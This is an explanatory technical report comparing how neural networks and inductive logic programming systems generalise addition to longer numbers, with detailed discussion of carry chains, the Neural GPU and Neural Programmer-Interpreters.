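# Adding longer numbers than those trained on: neural networks and logic-based learners compared

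## The claim, the test and the two kinds of learner

Addition is a standard test of whether a machine-learning system has learned a procedure or only memorised examples. The schoolbook method works on numbers of any length, so a learner that has the method should keep adding correctly as the numbers get longer. Researchers use the term *length generalisation* for correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. This report compares two kinds of learner. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, which a training process tunes until the outputs match the examples. Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for logical rules that, together with knowledge supplied beforehand, entail the examples.

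*Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and Muggleton, 2021) makes an often-repeated comparison. It says that a neural system trained to add 10-digit numbers might cope with 20 digits, but that at 100 digits "the predictive accuracy drastically decreases". It adds that inductive logic programming (ILP) can learn from small numbers of examples, "often from a single example". Stephen Muggleton founded the field of ILP in 1991.

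### Where the claim comes from

Cropper and colleagues credit the point about addition to Evans and Grefenstette's *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017; journal version 2018), which introduced a hybrid of ILP and neural networks. The paper lists weaknesses of neural systems that learn programs, including that performance "tails off sharply" on test data much larger than the training data. Its example uses the same three lengths. A system trained on numbers of length 10 may succeed at length 20, but at length 100 "the performance deteriorates".

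They also wrote, in a footnote that the later survey leaves out, that a network can avoid over-fitting "to an extent" if it learns from execution traces, which record every step the algorithm takes on an input. A network trained this way can learn programs that carry over to larger inputs. Their example was the system of Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, which is also one of the two systems they cite for the deterioration.

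The sources for the neural half are Reed and de Freitas's "Neural Programmer-Interpreters" and Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever's "Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms". For the ILP half, the survey cites "Bias reformulation for one-shot function induction", a 2014 paper by Lin and colleagues about transforming strings of text, and "Meta-interpretive learning from noisy images", a 2018 paper by Muggleton and colleagues.

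The wording of the claim varies slightly between papers. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) says that the network "can" generalise to 20 digits, while the four-author survey says that it "might". *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) attributes ILP's ability to learn from few examples to the strong inductive bias that background knowledge imposes. Background knowledge is the predicates and facts the user gives the system before it sees an example, and inductive bias is what makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. The 2021 survey extends this shorter paper, but its sentence about single examples no longer gives this reason.

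The neural half of the claim is about length, and the ILP half is about how many examples a learner needs to find a rule. These have little to do with each other. A network that needed a million short sums but then added 100-digit numbers perfectly would generalise very well to longer inputs despite needing a lot of data. A program that learned "take the fifth letter" from one five-letter word would need very little data, but it would be wrong about every longer word. The tasks differ too, since the ILP papers deal with strings and images and the neural papers deal with arithmetic, among other algorithms.

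Whether "accuracy decreases" also depends on how accuracy is measured. The usual measure for addition is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of test sums in which every digit of the answer is right. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently and at any length, will have an exact-match accuracy of about 90% at 10 digits, 82% at 20 and 37% at 100. This decline looks like what the claim describes, although the network is no worse at column 100 than at column 1. A network that fails as soon as it leaves its training range has a different problem. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) sets a strict standard for both accuracy and length. It argues that a child who understands addition does not occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong, so even 95% accuracy counts as not understanding it, and that a system that has really learned from 16-digit sums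 should be able to add numbers with a million digits. A less strict measure is the *extrapolation factor*, the longest length handled reliably divided by the longest length in training. A network trained on sums of up to 10 digits that reliably adds numbers of up to 20 digits has a factor of 2.

### Column addition as a table of 200 cases

Write the two numbers one under the other, units under units, and work from right to left. Each column holds a digit *a* from the upper number, a digit *b* from the lower one, and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column to its right. The rule for the column is:

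- output digit = (a + b + carry) mod 10, where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10
- new carry = 1 if a + b + carry is at least 10, otherwise 0

The units column starts with a carry of 0, leading zeros fill out the shorter number, and a carry left over at the end becomes a new first digit.

There are ten possibilities for *a*, ten for *b* and two for the carry, so 200 cases in all. A table of these cases could replace the formula. The same table works for numbers of any length, because addition repeats the same steps in each column: look up the case, write the digit and take the carry one column to the left.

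Here is 35,678 + 44,325:

| Column | a | b | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 80,003. In the tens, hundreds and thousands, the two digits add up to exactly 9, so each column passes on the carry it receives. A run of neighbouring columns that one carry has to pass through is called a *carry chain*. If the 8 in 35,678 is changed to a 4, the carry never starts and the answer is 79,999, which differs from 80,003 in every digit. So the leftmost digit of a sum can depend on the rightmost digits of the numbers, however far away they are. But long chains are rare in random sums, because only one pair of digits in ten adds up to 9. A learner that handles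 only short chains can therefore score well on random tests.

Two-digit sums already contain the whole addition table, since the tens column includes every pair of digits both with and without a carry. Shintani (2026) built an experiment on this fact in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data). Shintani trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The network got 92% of two-digit sums exactly right, averaged over five seeds (a seed is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data). When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, as 049+007 instead of 49+07, the score fell to 0.08%. On genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it was 0.02%.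 The training data covered the whole table, so missing entries can't explain these failures. The network had not learned to apply the table in a new layout, let alone to a new column.

### Why short sums never settle long ones

Strictly speaking, short sums alone cannot determine how to add longer numbers, however many sums there are. For any length *n*, there is a function that adds correctly when both numbers have at most *n* digits and otherwise returns 0. Another adds normally but ignores carries from columns beyond *n*, and there are endless others. They all agree with addition on numbers of up to *n* digits, so more examples of that length cannot rule them out.

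Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives a smaller example. A learner sees 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Asked what goes with 7, people say 7. But the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" fits the four examples just as well, and it gives 6. Neither answer is logically better, so the learner's choice comes from its inductive bias.

E. Mark Gold proved a much more general result in 1967. As Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) recount it in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, no algorithm can identify every computable function from input–output pairs alone, even if it receives an endless supply of pairs and can keep revising its guess. This limit applies to learning the whole class and does not rule out learning addition with a bias that suits it. A learner that always chose the simplest rule consistent with its examples would be a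 good candidate. However, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) cautions that even this learner may need impractically long training inputs before it can eliminate the wrong rules, and until then an experimenter would see no length generalisation.

So when a network and an ILP system perform differently on long inputs, the explanation probably lies in their biases, which come from very different sources.

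### How a network learns

The adjustable numbers in a network are its *weights*, and they start at random values. To train on sums, a researcher first encodes each sum as a list of numbers, often with one input for each symbol that could stand at each position (a *one-hot* encoding). The network computes an answer from the inputs and the current weights. A loss function then measures how far that answer is from the right one. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which is to say, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training algorithm moves every weight a small step the other way:

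new weight = old weight − learning rate × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

This is *gradient descent*, and *back-propagation* is the usual way to calculate the rates of change, layer by layer. The process repeats many times over the training examples until the loss is small.

The loss measures error only on the sums in the training set. Very many settings of the weights fit these short sums, and which one training reaches depends on how the units connect, the encoding, the order of the examples and the random seed. Together these make up the network's inductive bias. Nobody states that bias as an explicit rule, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how it affects sums of 100-digit numbers.

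### How an ILP system learns

An ILP problem has three parts: background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The system looks for a set of rules which, added to the background knowledge, entails the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Cropper and colleagues illustrate this with the task of returning the last letter of a word, given that "inductive" goes with e, "logic" with c and "programming" with g. The background knowledge defines three operations on lists: *head* gives the first element, *tail* gives everything after the first element, and *empty* holds of a list with nothing in it. An ILP system can then find a two-rule program, written here with full names for the variables:

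```
last(Word, Letter) :- head(Word, Letter), tail(Word, Rest), empty(Rest).
last(Word, Letter) :- tail(Word, Rest), last(Rest, Letter).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Under the upper rule, a word's first letter is also its last if nothing follows it. Under the lower rule, the last letter of a word's tail is also the last letter of the word. Applied to "logic", the lower rule strips letters from the front, leaving "ogic", "gic", "ic" and finally "c", and the upper rule then returns c. A rule that refers to itself in this way is *recursive*. Recursion gives length generalisation because it lets two lines cover words of any length. A system without it would need a separate rule for each word length.

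The examples can still underdetermine the program, however. If the two tests involving *tail* and *empty* are removed from the upper rule, the resulting program accepts every letter of the word. It still entails all three positive examples, and only a negative example (say, that "logic" does not go with g) excludes it. Similarly, if "logic" is the only positive example, "return the fifth letter" fits it. Written as a logic program, this rule takes six atoms (an atom is one predicate with its arguments) and the correct recursive program takes seven, so a system that simply selects the smallest program would return the fifth-letter rule. Adding "inductive" as a second positive example would correct this, and so would a prior limit on the length of a rule.

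Restrictions of that sort are central to ILP. The space of possible programs is infinite, so the user narrows it with a *language bias*, and the system searches what is left. A recent system called Popper proposes a program, tests it on the examples and learns from the failure: if the program entails a negative example, every more general program will too, and Popper discards them all at once. Another, Metagol, relies on *metarules*, templates that fix the shape of a rule and leave the predicate names open. One of them, the tail-recursion metarule, is

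P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), P(C,B)

Substituting *last* for P and *tail* for Q, and reading A, B and C as the word, the letter and the rest, gives exactly the lower line of the last-letter program. A user who supplies this template has already given the system the form of a recursive solution, and the system only has to fill in the names. Cropper and colleagues write that Metagol is extremely efficient with suitable metarules and "almost useless" without them.

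Cropper and Dumančić mention as a strength of ILP that a user can define addition over all the natural numbers in one short clause and give it to the learner as background knowledge. In a test of learning to add long numbers, however, that clause would supply what the learner is meant to learn.

### Architecture or data

If a network trained on 10-digit sums fails on 100-digit sums, one explanation is its *architecture*, the way its units connect. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued this in the 1998 paper, using a simpler function than addition, the identity function f(x) = x.

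Marcus gave networks ten inputs and ten outputs, one for each digit of a binary number, and trained them to copy the input. Networks trained on all 1,024 patterns learned the task. Networks trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on odd ones. Given 1111111111, they produced 1111111110. Adding hidden units or layers, or changing the learning rate or training order, did not help. When Marcus informally tested people on a five-digit version, they routinely copied the final 1.

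The reason lies in the update rule. For a weight leading from unit *i* to output *j*, back-propagation gives

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at *j* × activation of *i*

If input *i* is 0 in every training example, the product is 0 and the weight never changes. The error signal at *j* also depends only on output *j* and its own target, so what the other nine outputs have learned about copying does not affect the tenth. Marcus grants that the network's answer is a reasonable induction, since the last digit had always been 0, but it isn't the one people make.

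On this account, such networks lack an operation over variables. A computer's copy instruction treats x as a placeholder and does the same thing to every bit, including a bit that has never been 1 before. Long sums pose a similar problem. If each column has its own weights and the training sums stop at ten columns, the network doesn't learn what to do with the eleventh, just as it didn't learn what to do with a 1 in that last binary digit. Marcus's closest example is a network that predicts which way a balance beam will tip. After training on beams of width four, it can't deal reliably with a weight on the fifth point. But Marcus (2020) concedes in *The Next Decade in AI* that having variables doesn't explain how anyone learns a rule.

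In the book chapter *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) limits the argument, because a network with a single input unit for the whole number, and a linear connection from that unit to the output, necessarily extends what it learns to all numbers. The failure occurs in networks that spread one variable over several units and are trained by back-propagation. Linearity matters too. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), networks with non-linear units learned to reproduce single numbers between −5 and 5, but their errors rose steeply on either side of that range.

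Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, made the dependence on encoding precise. Let L(D, w) be the rating a learner gives to a word w after training on data D, and let τ be a relabelling of the words. Suppose that τ leaves the training data unchanged, so τ(D) = D, and that relabelling everything makes no difference to the learner, so L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Then L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w), so the learner cannot tell w from τ(w). For example, suppose the learner is trained that AA and BB are good words and AB is a bad one, and never sees Y or Z. Swapping Y and Z in second place leaves the training data unchanged but turns YY into YZ, so the learner has to rate the two alike. Gradient descent with one-hot inputs meets the conditions, apart from the randomness of the starting weights. When each letter switched on three of 26 shared bits, the networks in their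 experiments rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY on average, though far from perfectly.

That result partly supports the other explanation, that the trouble lies in the data, their format or the training procedure. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) answered Marcus in *Extrapolation in NLP* by solving the even–odd task in four ways. Their plain one-layer network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on odd numbers. Swapping the inputs, so that the digit 1 was fed in as 0 and the digit 0 as 1, cut the error to about 0.00001. This works because the last input is then always on during training, so its weight gets trained. They call it "at best a cheap hack", which seems fair, as it would fail if another digit were always 1 in the training data. Another of their solutions was convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at each position along the number. This also solved the task and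 works for numbers of any size, but it changes the architecture and builds in the assumption that all columns work alike.

Others doubt that the task proves much. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) argues that people find it easy because input and output positions clearly correspond, and that many tasks have no such correspondence. Column addition has one if the learner can tell which digits belong in the same column.

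Researchers have tried many changes of format for addition, including labels that mark matching digits, new position encodings (the information that tells a transformer where each symbol stands), answers written backwards and written-out working. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that such changes usually let models add numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect exact-match accuracy. More data of the same kind may not help. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that, on a set of pattern-recognition tasks, ten times as many training strings made no difference to which tasks transformers could extend to longer inputs. Changing the kind of data can have more effect. In Shintani's experiment, three redesigned ways of representing position left the score on zero-padded sums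 at or near zero, while training on some sums in that padded layout raised it to 44%. The score on genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds still stayed at zero.

Papazov and colleagues changed the training signal by giving their networks step-by-step records of worked sums. Each step showed the symbol read, the symbol written and the direction of the next move. From 250 such records of decimal sums, none with numbers longer than 3 digits, a network learned to add correctly at 5,000 digits, the longest length tried and more than 1,600 times the training length. Two older recurrent designs also reached extreme lengths on binary arithmetic, which suggests that the result does not depend on one particular architecture. Still, all of these networks read a grid one cell at a time and used the same weights at every cell, so no column could be left untrained in the way that Marcus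 described. Papazov and colleagues count both the step-by-step records and the cell-by-cell design among the necessary ingredients, but an experiment that changes both together cannot show how much each contributes.

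## The Neural GPU: right on random sums, wrong on long carries

One of the two systems cited for the claim about neural networks did far better than the claim suggests. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained a network on binary sums of up to 20 bits, and it made no errors when tested on 2,000-bit sums. A year later, Sutskever and two other researchers showed that networks of this kind fail on some long sums that random testing almost never produces, such as 999…9 + 1.

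### How the network works

The input is a single row of symbols containing one number, a plus sign and the other number, with each number's units bit first. For 5 + 14 the row is 1010+0111, and the correct output is 11001, which is 19. Two numbers of *d* bits make a row of n = 2d + 1 symbols. Bits that belong in the same column are d + 1 places apart, so the network has to bring each pair together before adding them. Kaiser and Sutskever chose this layout because placing the paired bits side by side would make the task too easy. A machine with a small fixed number of states could then add the numbers, and a variant of an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 can learn such a machine without a neural network.

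The computation has four steps:

1. The network sets up a grid *n* cells long and 4 cells wide, with 24 numbers in each cell. It writes each input symbol into one cell of the first column, as a list of 24 learned numbers, and fills the rest of the grid with zeros.
2. A convolution computes new values for every cell from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, with the same weights everywhere on the grid.
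3. The network applies two such convolutional updates, one after the other, and repeats the pair *n* times.
4. For each cell of the first column, the network scores every possible output symbol and writes the one with the highest score.

The updates in step 2 are *gated*, which means that each cell can hold on to its old contents:

new state = u × old state + (1 − u) × candidate

The network computes a new gate value *u*, between 0 and 1, for every number in every cell. Where *u* is close to 1, the network mostly keeps the old value, and where *u* is close to 0, it mostly replaces that value with the candidate. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Without gates, information would be hard to preserve over dozens of updates.

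Kaiser and Sutskever compare this design to a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change at once by the same rule, each according to the state of its neighbours. The main differences are that the Neural GPU has gates and its cells hold continuous values instead of a few discrete states. A cellular automaton can multiply two *n*-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to *n*, so *n* rounds of local updates should be plenty for addition.

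The design also avoids the problem of untrained columns that Marcus described, because the network uses more cells and more rounds for a longer number but no new weights. (Looped transformers later used the same idea of repeating layers more often for longer inputs.) If a Neural GPU fails on long sums, the cause must be something other than untrained columns.

### Results on random sums

Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU with two other networks. The first was an LSTM with attention. An LSTM reads symbols one at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, and attention lets it look back at any part of the input. The second was a stack-augmented network, which can also push symbols onto a stack and take them off. The table gives exact-match accuracy on binary addition.

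| Length of the numbers | Neural GPU | Stack-augmented network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits (longest in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The LSTM comes closest to the survey's description but does worse, already failing at 25 bits. It had about 200,000 weights to the Neural GPU's 30,000 and was trained with the same techniques, so neither size nor training effort explains the gap.

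The training program moved to longer numbers in stages. It introduced 7-bit numbers, for example, only once the network got more than 90% of 6-bit sums right, although one batch in five used a random length up to 20 bits. It also blanked out a small share of the grid's values at random (*dropout*), which made many more of the networks generalise. Training used about 10,000 sums of each length, or 200,000 in all. With only 100 sums of each length, some networks still added 200-bit numbers correctly.

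Each figure in the table is the best of 729 runs. Kaiser and Sutskever tried every combination of three settings for six training options (3⁶ = 729), each with a new random seed. They also ran the stack-augmented network with 729 seeds. Many of the Neural GPUs worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked without error at 2,000. Averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect results on binary tasks.

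Picking the best network by its score on long sums uses those sums to choose among the rules that fit the short ones, even though no network trained on them. So the table is good evidence that this architecture can represent a rule that works on random 2,000-bit sums, but much weaker evidence that training on short sums leads to such a rule.

### The carries that random tests missed

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained networks that got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond training. In binary, the same networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 steps, and in decimal most became unreliable after about 6.

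The problem had gone unnoticed because long carry chains are rare in random sums. A binary column passes on a carry when it contains one 0 and one 1, which happens half the time. The chance that *k* columns in a row pass on a carry is therefore 2 to the power −*k*, or about one in a million for 20 columns. In decimal the chance falls to 10 to the power −*k*.

A longer sum offers more places for a long carry to start, but this helps surprisingly little. Designers of early computers cared about the question because carries limit the speed of an adding circuit, and in 1946 Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed that the longest carry chain in a random *n*-bit sum averages at most log₂ n + 1. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, give a more exact formula, which counts the column where the carry starts as part of the chain:

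probability of a chain of at least k columns ≈ 1 − e^(−n / 2^(k+1))

For 2,000-bit numbers, the longest chain averages about 10 columns. A carry that starts in one column and crosses at least 20 more occurs in only about one sum in 2,100. The numbers in the 2015 test were 100 times as long as those in training, but their carries were mostly no longer than carries in the training sums.

By the same arithmetic, a training set of 10,000 random binary sums of each length up to 20 should include about 20 carries that cross 12 columns or more and perhaps one that crosses 15. A decimal training set of that size should include about five carries that cross 5 columns and probably none that cross 7. The networks failed on carries a little longer than these. This suggests they had learned to pass a carry about as far as the training sums required, although the estimate assumes that the 2016 networks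 trained on as many sums as the 2015 networks did.

Price and colleagues tried to fix this by adding sums with long carries to the training data. These sums had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than that. The trained networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30. The extrapolation factor of a typical Neural GPU was therefore less than 1.5 when measured by carry length instead of number of digits.

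A few networks did much better. Price and colleagues trained a decimal-addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded, for each, the carry length at which it began to get more than half of the sums wrong:

- 94% of the networks broke down at carries of 7 to 9 digits.
- 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits.
- About 1% lasted to at least 52, and the best one to 112.

Hardly any networks fell between 9 and 33. It looks as if training finds two quite different kinds of solution, and the seed decides which. The rarer kind carries well beyond the 20 digits of the training sums, so it must be closer to the real rule, but it still breaks down eventually. As the architecture and the task were the same in all 1,121 runs, neither can explain why one network stopped at 8 and another at 112. (Transformers trained on addition also vary a great deal from seed to seed.)

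Trying more seeds is impractical. Price and colleagues roughly extrapolate that it would take 200 million attempts to get a network that can carry across 1,000 digits. A power law drawn through their rounded figures of 5% at 33 digits and 1% at 52 gives a few million. The number is therefore very uncertain, but either estimate is far too many attempts for learning to add.

The networks had a different weakness in multiplication. One that could multiply random 100-digit numbers multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded like this. Networks trained from different random seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several of them can remove the problem. But all of the networks consistently failed on long carries, so the averaging that worked so well in 2015 is unlikely to help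 with those.

### A random 100-digit sum beside 999…9 + 1

*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) classifies columns by the sum of their two digits. A column *generates* a carry if the sum is 10 or more, *propagates* one if it is 9, and *kills* one if it is 8 or less. The carry out depends on the carry in only when the column propagates.

This lets us calculate how well a faulty rule would score. Suppose a network finds the carry into each column by looking only at the six columns to its right. The rule is correct if any of those columns generates or kills a carry. If all six propagate, the rule assumes the carry is 0.

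| | Random 100-digit sum | 999…9 + 1 (one hundred 9s) |
|---|---|---|
| Columns that generate a carry | about 45 | 1 |
| Columns that propagate a carry | about 10 | 99 |
| Columns that kill a carry | about 45 | 0 |
| Furthest that any carry travels | usually 1 or 2 columns | 99 columns |
| Six-column rule | wrong on about one sum in 24,000 | wrong in 94 of the 101 digits |

In 999…9 + 1, the units column generates a carry. The units column is within the rule's range for the next six columns, so the rule correctly gives seven 0s. From the eighth column on, the range contains only propagating columns, so the rule treats the carry as 0 and gives a 9 each time. The result is ninety-three 9s followed by seven 0s, but the correct answer is a 1 followed by a hundred 0s. On random sums, the same rule would score 99.996%. Nobody has shown that the Neural GPU follows this particular rule, but a rule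 of this type would produce the pattern that Price and colleagues found.

Random sums are a good test of whether a network can pair up the right digits at a new length, apply all 200 entries of the addition table in new columns, and handle short carries. The sum 999…9 + 1 tests whether the network can carry a 1 across the whole number. It is a poor test on its own because it uses only a few entries of the table, and a network that always wrote a 1 followed by 0s would pass.

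Kim and No tested long carries separately from long numbers by training and testing small models on sums of the same length, 32 digits. They used masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. With ordinary training, a model got 100% of random sums right and 99.2% of sums with a chain of at least 28 propagating columns. When the researchers made the same model fill in the units first and work leftwards, it solved every sum they tried. A different training method, which gives extra weight to digits that the model already predicts confidently, produced a model that scored 99.9% on random sums but 2.6% on the long chains. So a network can fail on long carries even when the numbers are no longer than those it was trained on.

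### Later versions and later tests

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, tried to make good results depend less on luck. They replaced the smooth curves inside the gates with straight lines that stop at fixed limits, and added a penalty to keep values from getting stuck beyond those limits. They also added *diagonal gates*, which let a cell copy the contents of a neighbouring cell and so help bring distant digits together. The straight lines and the penalty together improved generalisation the most.

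Freivalds and Liepins tested the new version on binary multiplication, which is harder than addition, again training on numbers of up to 20 bits. It needed about 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original, and all five runs came close to 100% accuracy on 200-bit numbers. At 2,000 bits, all five exceeded 90% and two exceeded 99%. These figures are more flattering than Kaiser and Sutskever's because they are the share of correct bits, not of correct answers. Even the best network got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong at 2,000 bits, and most of the networks made a few mistakes on short inputs too. Freivalds and Liepins write that generalisation to any length without a single error "is not yet achieved". They tested only random inputs, so it is unclear whether their changes help with long carries.

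Researchers have since used worst-case tests on transformers too. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used both random sums and sums with the longest carry chain possible at that length. When labels marked matching digits, the networks could add longer random sums than those they trained on, whether they wrote the answer with the units first or in the usual order. On the worst-case sums, only those that wrote the units first succeeded. After Zhou and colleagues made every carry length equally common in the training data, the networks that wrote answers in the usual order also began to pass the worst-case test at new lengths. Price and colleagues had much less success with a similar change, so whether long carries in the training data help beyond the training length seems to depend on the network.

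In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on at least 500 sums for each carry length up to 20. The transformers had first trained on sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. Accuracy stayed close to perfect when the numbers and the answer were both written with the units first, but dropped to 80% for carries of length 20 when they were written in the usual order.

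*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports lower accuracy on longer carry chains and notes that chains of up to four columns cover 99.8% of random cases. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), however, used only random sums because its analysis found that carries were not a major obstacle. The two findings are compatible, because the models in that study wrote the units digit first, and models using this order handled long carries in experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

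Sums that only look as if they will produce a long carry can be harder than sums that do. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model on sums of up to six digits. They got 96.8–100% right when a carry ran through every digit, but only 65.6–73.8% when the digits suggested a long chain of carries and none formed. Testing only sums like 999…9 + 1 would have missed this weakness.

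Some structured tests also fail to test long carries. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* calls length generalisation "robust" only if a network can also add numbers made of one repeated digit. By this measure, it reports that the Neural GPU manages no more than 20 digits in binary addition, against at least 2,000 on random numbers. The paper's own network, trained on step-by-step records, passed at 3,850 binary and 2,450 decimal digits, where the computer ran out of memory. But no carry travels far in these sums. In 444…4 + 555…5, every column would pass on a carry but none ever starts, and in 777…7 + 555…5, every column produces its own. The six-column rule would therefore add all 100 pairs of repeated decimal digits correctly.

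Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained neural cellular automata, which are closely related to the Neural GPU, to add binary numbers laid out on a grid. They tested two 8-bit adders on all 65,536 pairs of inputs, which is feasible with numbers this short, and found 7 errors in one and 6 in the other. In 127 + 1, the carry crosses the grid as a visible wave, and across three adders each extra column in a carry chain took about 3.5 more steps. When they switched off one of the 16 values in every cell of an 8-bit adder, 90% of the sums without a carry stayed correct, but only 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more bits did. Adders trained on numbers of 3 bits or more got at least 98% of output bits right at every width up to 8. However, three of the four networks that they left running past the trained number of steps soon lost most of their correct answers.

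The cellular automaton in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* avoids this kind of drift by rounding each cell to one of a few symbols after every update, which removes small errors before they can build up. The computation stops when no cell changes. After training on 16-bit numbers, it added both random million-bit numbers and the worst case, 111…1 + 1, without error. The random sum took 22 steps and the worst case 1,000,001. This network has only 99 weights, and its structure closely resembles a Neural GPU's. But its training data gave the correct next state for every cell, whereas Kaiser and Sutskever's network was trained only on sums and their answers. Its success with long carries may be due to the rounding or to this extra information, and the experiment does not separate the two.

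## Neural programs taught from execution traces

The other system cited for the claim is the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI). Reed and de Freitas (*Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, 2015) trained it on sums of up to 20 digits, and it made no mistakes at any length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. But it learned from step-by-step execution traces of the schoolbook method, which give a network much more information than sums and their answers.

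### A network that calls subprograms

The network works on a pad with four rows: one for each input number, one for the carries and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer, and all four pointers start in the rightmost column. At each step the network receives only the digits under the pointers, which is about one column of the pad however long the numbers are.

It adds by running small programs that call one another:

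- ADD adds two whole numbers by calling ADD1 and LSHIFT.
- ADD1 adds a single column and calls CARRY if necessary.
- CARRY writes a 1 in the carry row, one column to the left.
- LSHIFT moves the pointers one column to the left.
- ACT performs one elementary action, which is either moving one pointer or writing one digit.

A single LSTM runs all of these programs. What distinguishes ADD from CARRY is a short list of learned numbers, which the LSTM receives as an extra input while that program is running. A step goes like this:

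1. The LSTM takes in the digits under the pointers, the numbers that identify the current program, any arguments passed to that program, and its own *hidden state*, which is its memory of what has happened since the program began.
2. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished.
3. If the next program is ACT, the pad changes. For any other program, the system stores the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of zeros. When the new program finishes, the caller resumes with its old hidden state.

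Training maximises the probability of the correct trace. At every step, the score is

log P(correct next program) + log P(correct arguments) + log P(correct choice to stop or go on)

so the network gets feedback on every decision along the way as well as on the digits of the answer.

### The trace for 96 + 125

Reed and de Freitas print the trace that their trained network produced for 96 + 125 = 221.

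| Column | Program | Elementary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Units: 6 + 5 = 11 | ADD1 | write 1 in the answer row |
| | CARRY | move the carry pointer left, write 1, move it back |
| | LSHIFT | move all four pointers left |
| Tens: 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | ADD1 | write 2 in the answer row |
| | CARRY | move the carry pointer left, write 1, move it back |
| | LSHIFT | move all four pointers left |
| Hundreds: 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | ADD1 | write 2 in the answer row |
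| | LSHIFT | move all four pointers left |

That makes 21 elementary actions and eight subprogram calls for an answer of three digits.

The pad also means that an NPI never has to send a carry further than one column. It writes the carry in the next column, then moves left and reads it. In 999…9 + 1, it repeatedly handles the same case, a 9 and a 0 with a carry of 1. In the Neural GPU, a carry has to travel across the grid, and the typical network lost it after a certain distance. Reed and de Freitas don't report a separate test of long carries, but the NPI's design gives little reason to expect trouble with them.

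### The same LSTM with different layouts

The result for 3,000 digits comes from an appendix that Reed and de Freitas added in response to reviewers. They trained the NPI on 32 examples for lengths 1 to 20 (probably 32 of each length, or 640 in all). For comparison, they trained ordinary LSTMs to turn sums into answers without traces.

| Learner | How it receives the sum and gives the answer | Longest sums it handled |
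|---|---|---|
| NPI | on the four-row pad, with traces in training | 3,000 digits, the longest tried |
| LSTM, "easy" version | one column at a time from the units, writing each answer digit at once | just over 2,000 digits |
| LSTM, "stacked" version | one column at a time from the units, writing the answer only after the last column | barely more than 5 digits |
| LSTM, plain version | one number after the other, then the answer | one or two digits |

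The two middle rows make the most useful comparison. In both, the LSTM reads matching digits together, starting with the units, and receives no trace. The easy version had twice as many examples as the NPI, and the stacked version had "far more data", but the easy version handled numbers about 400 times as long as the stacked version did.

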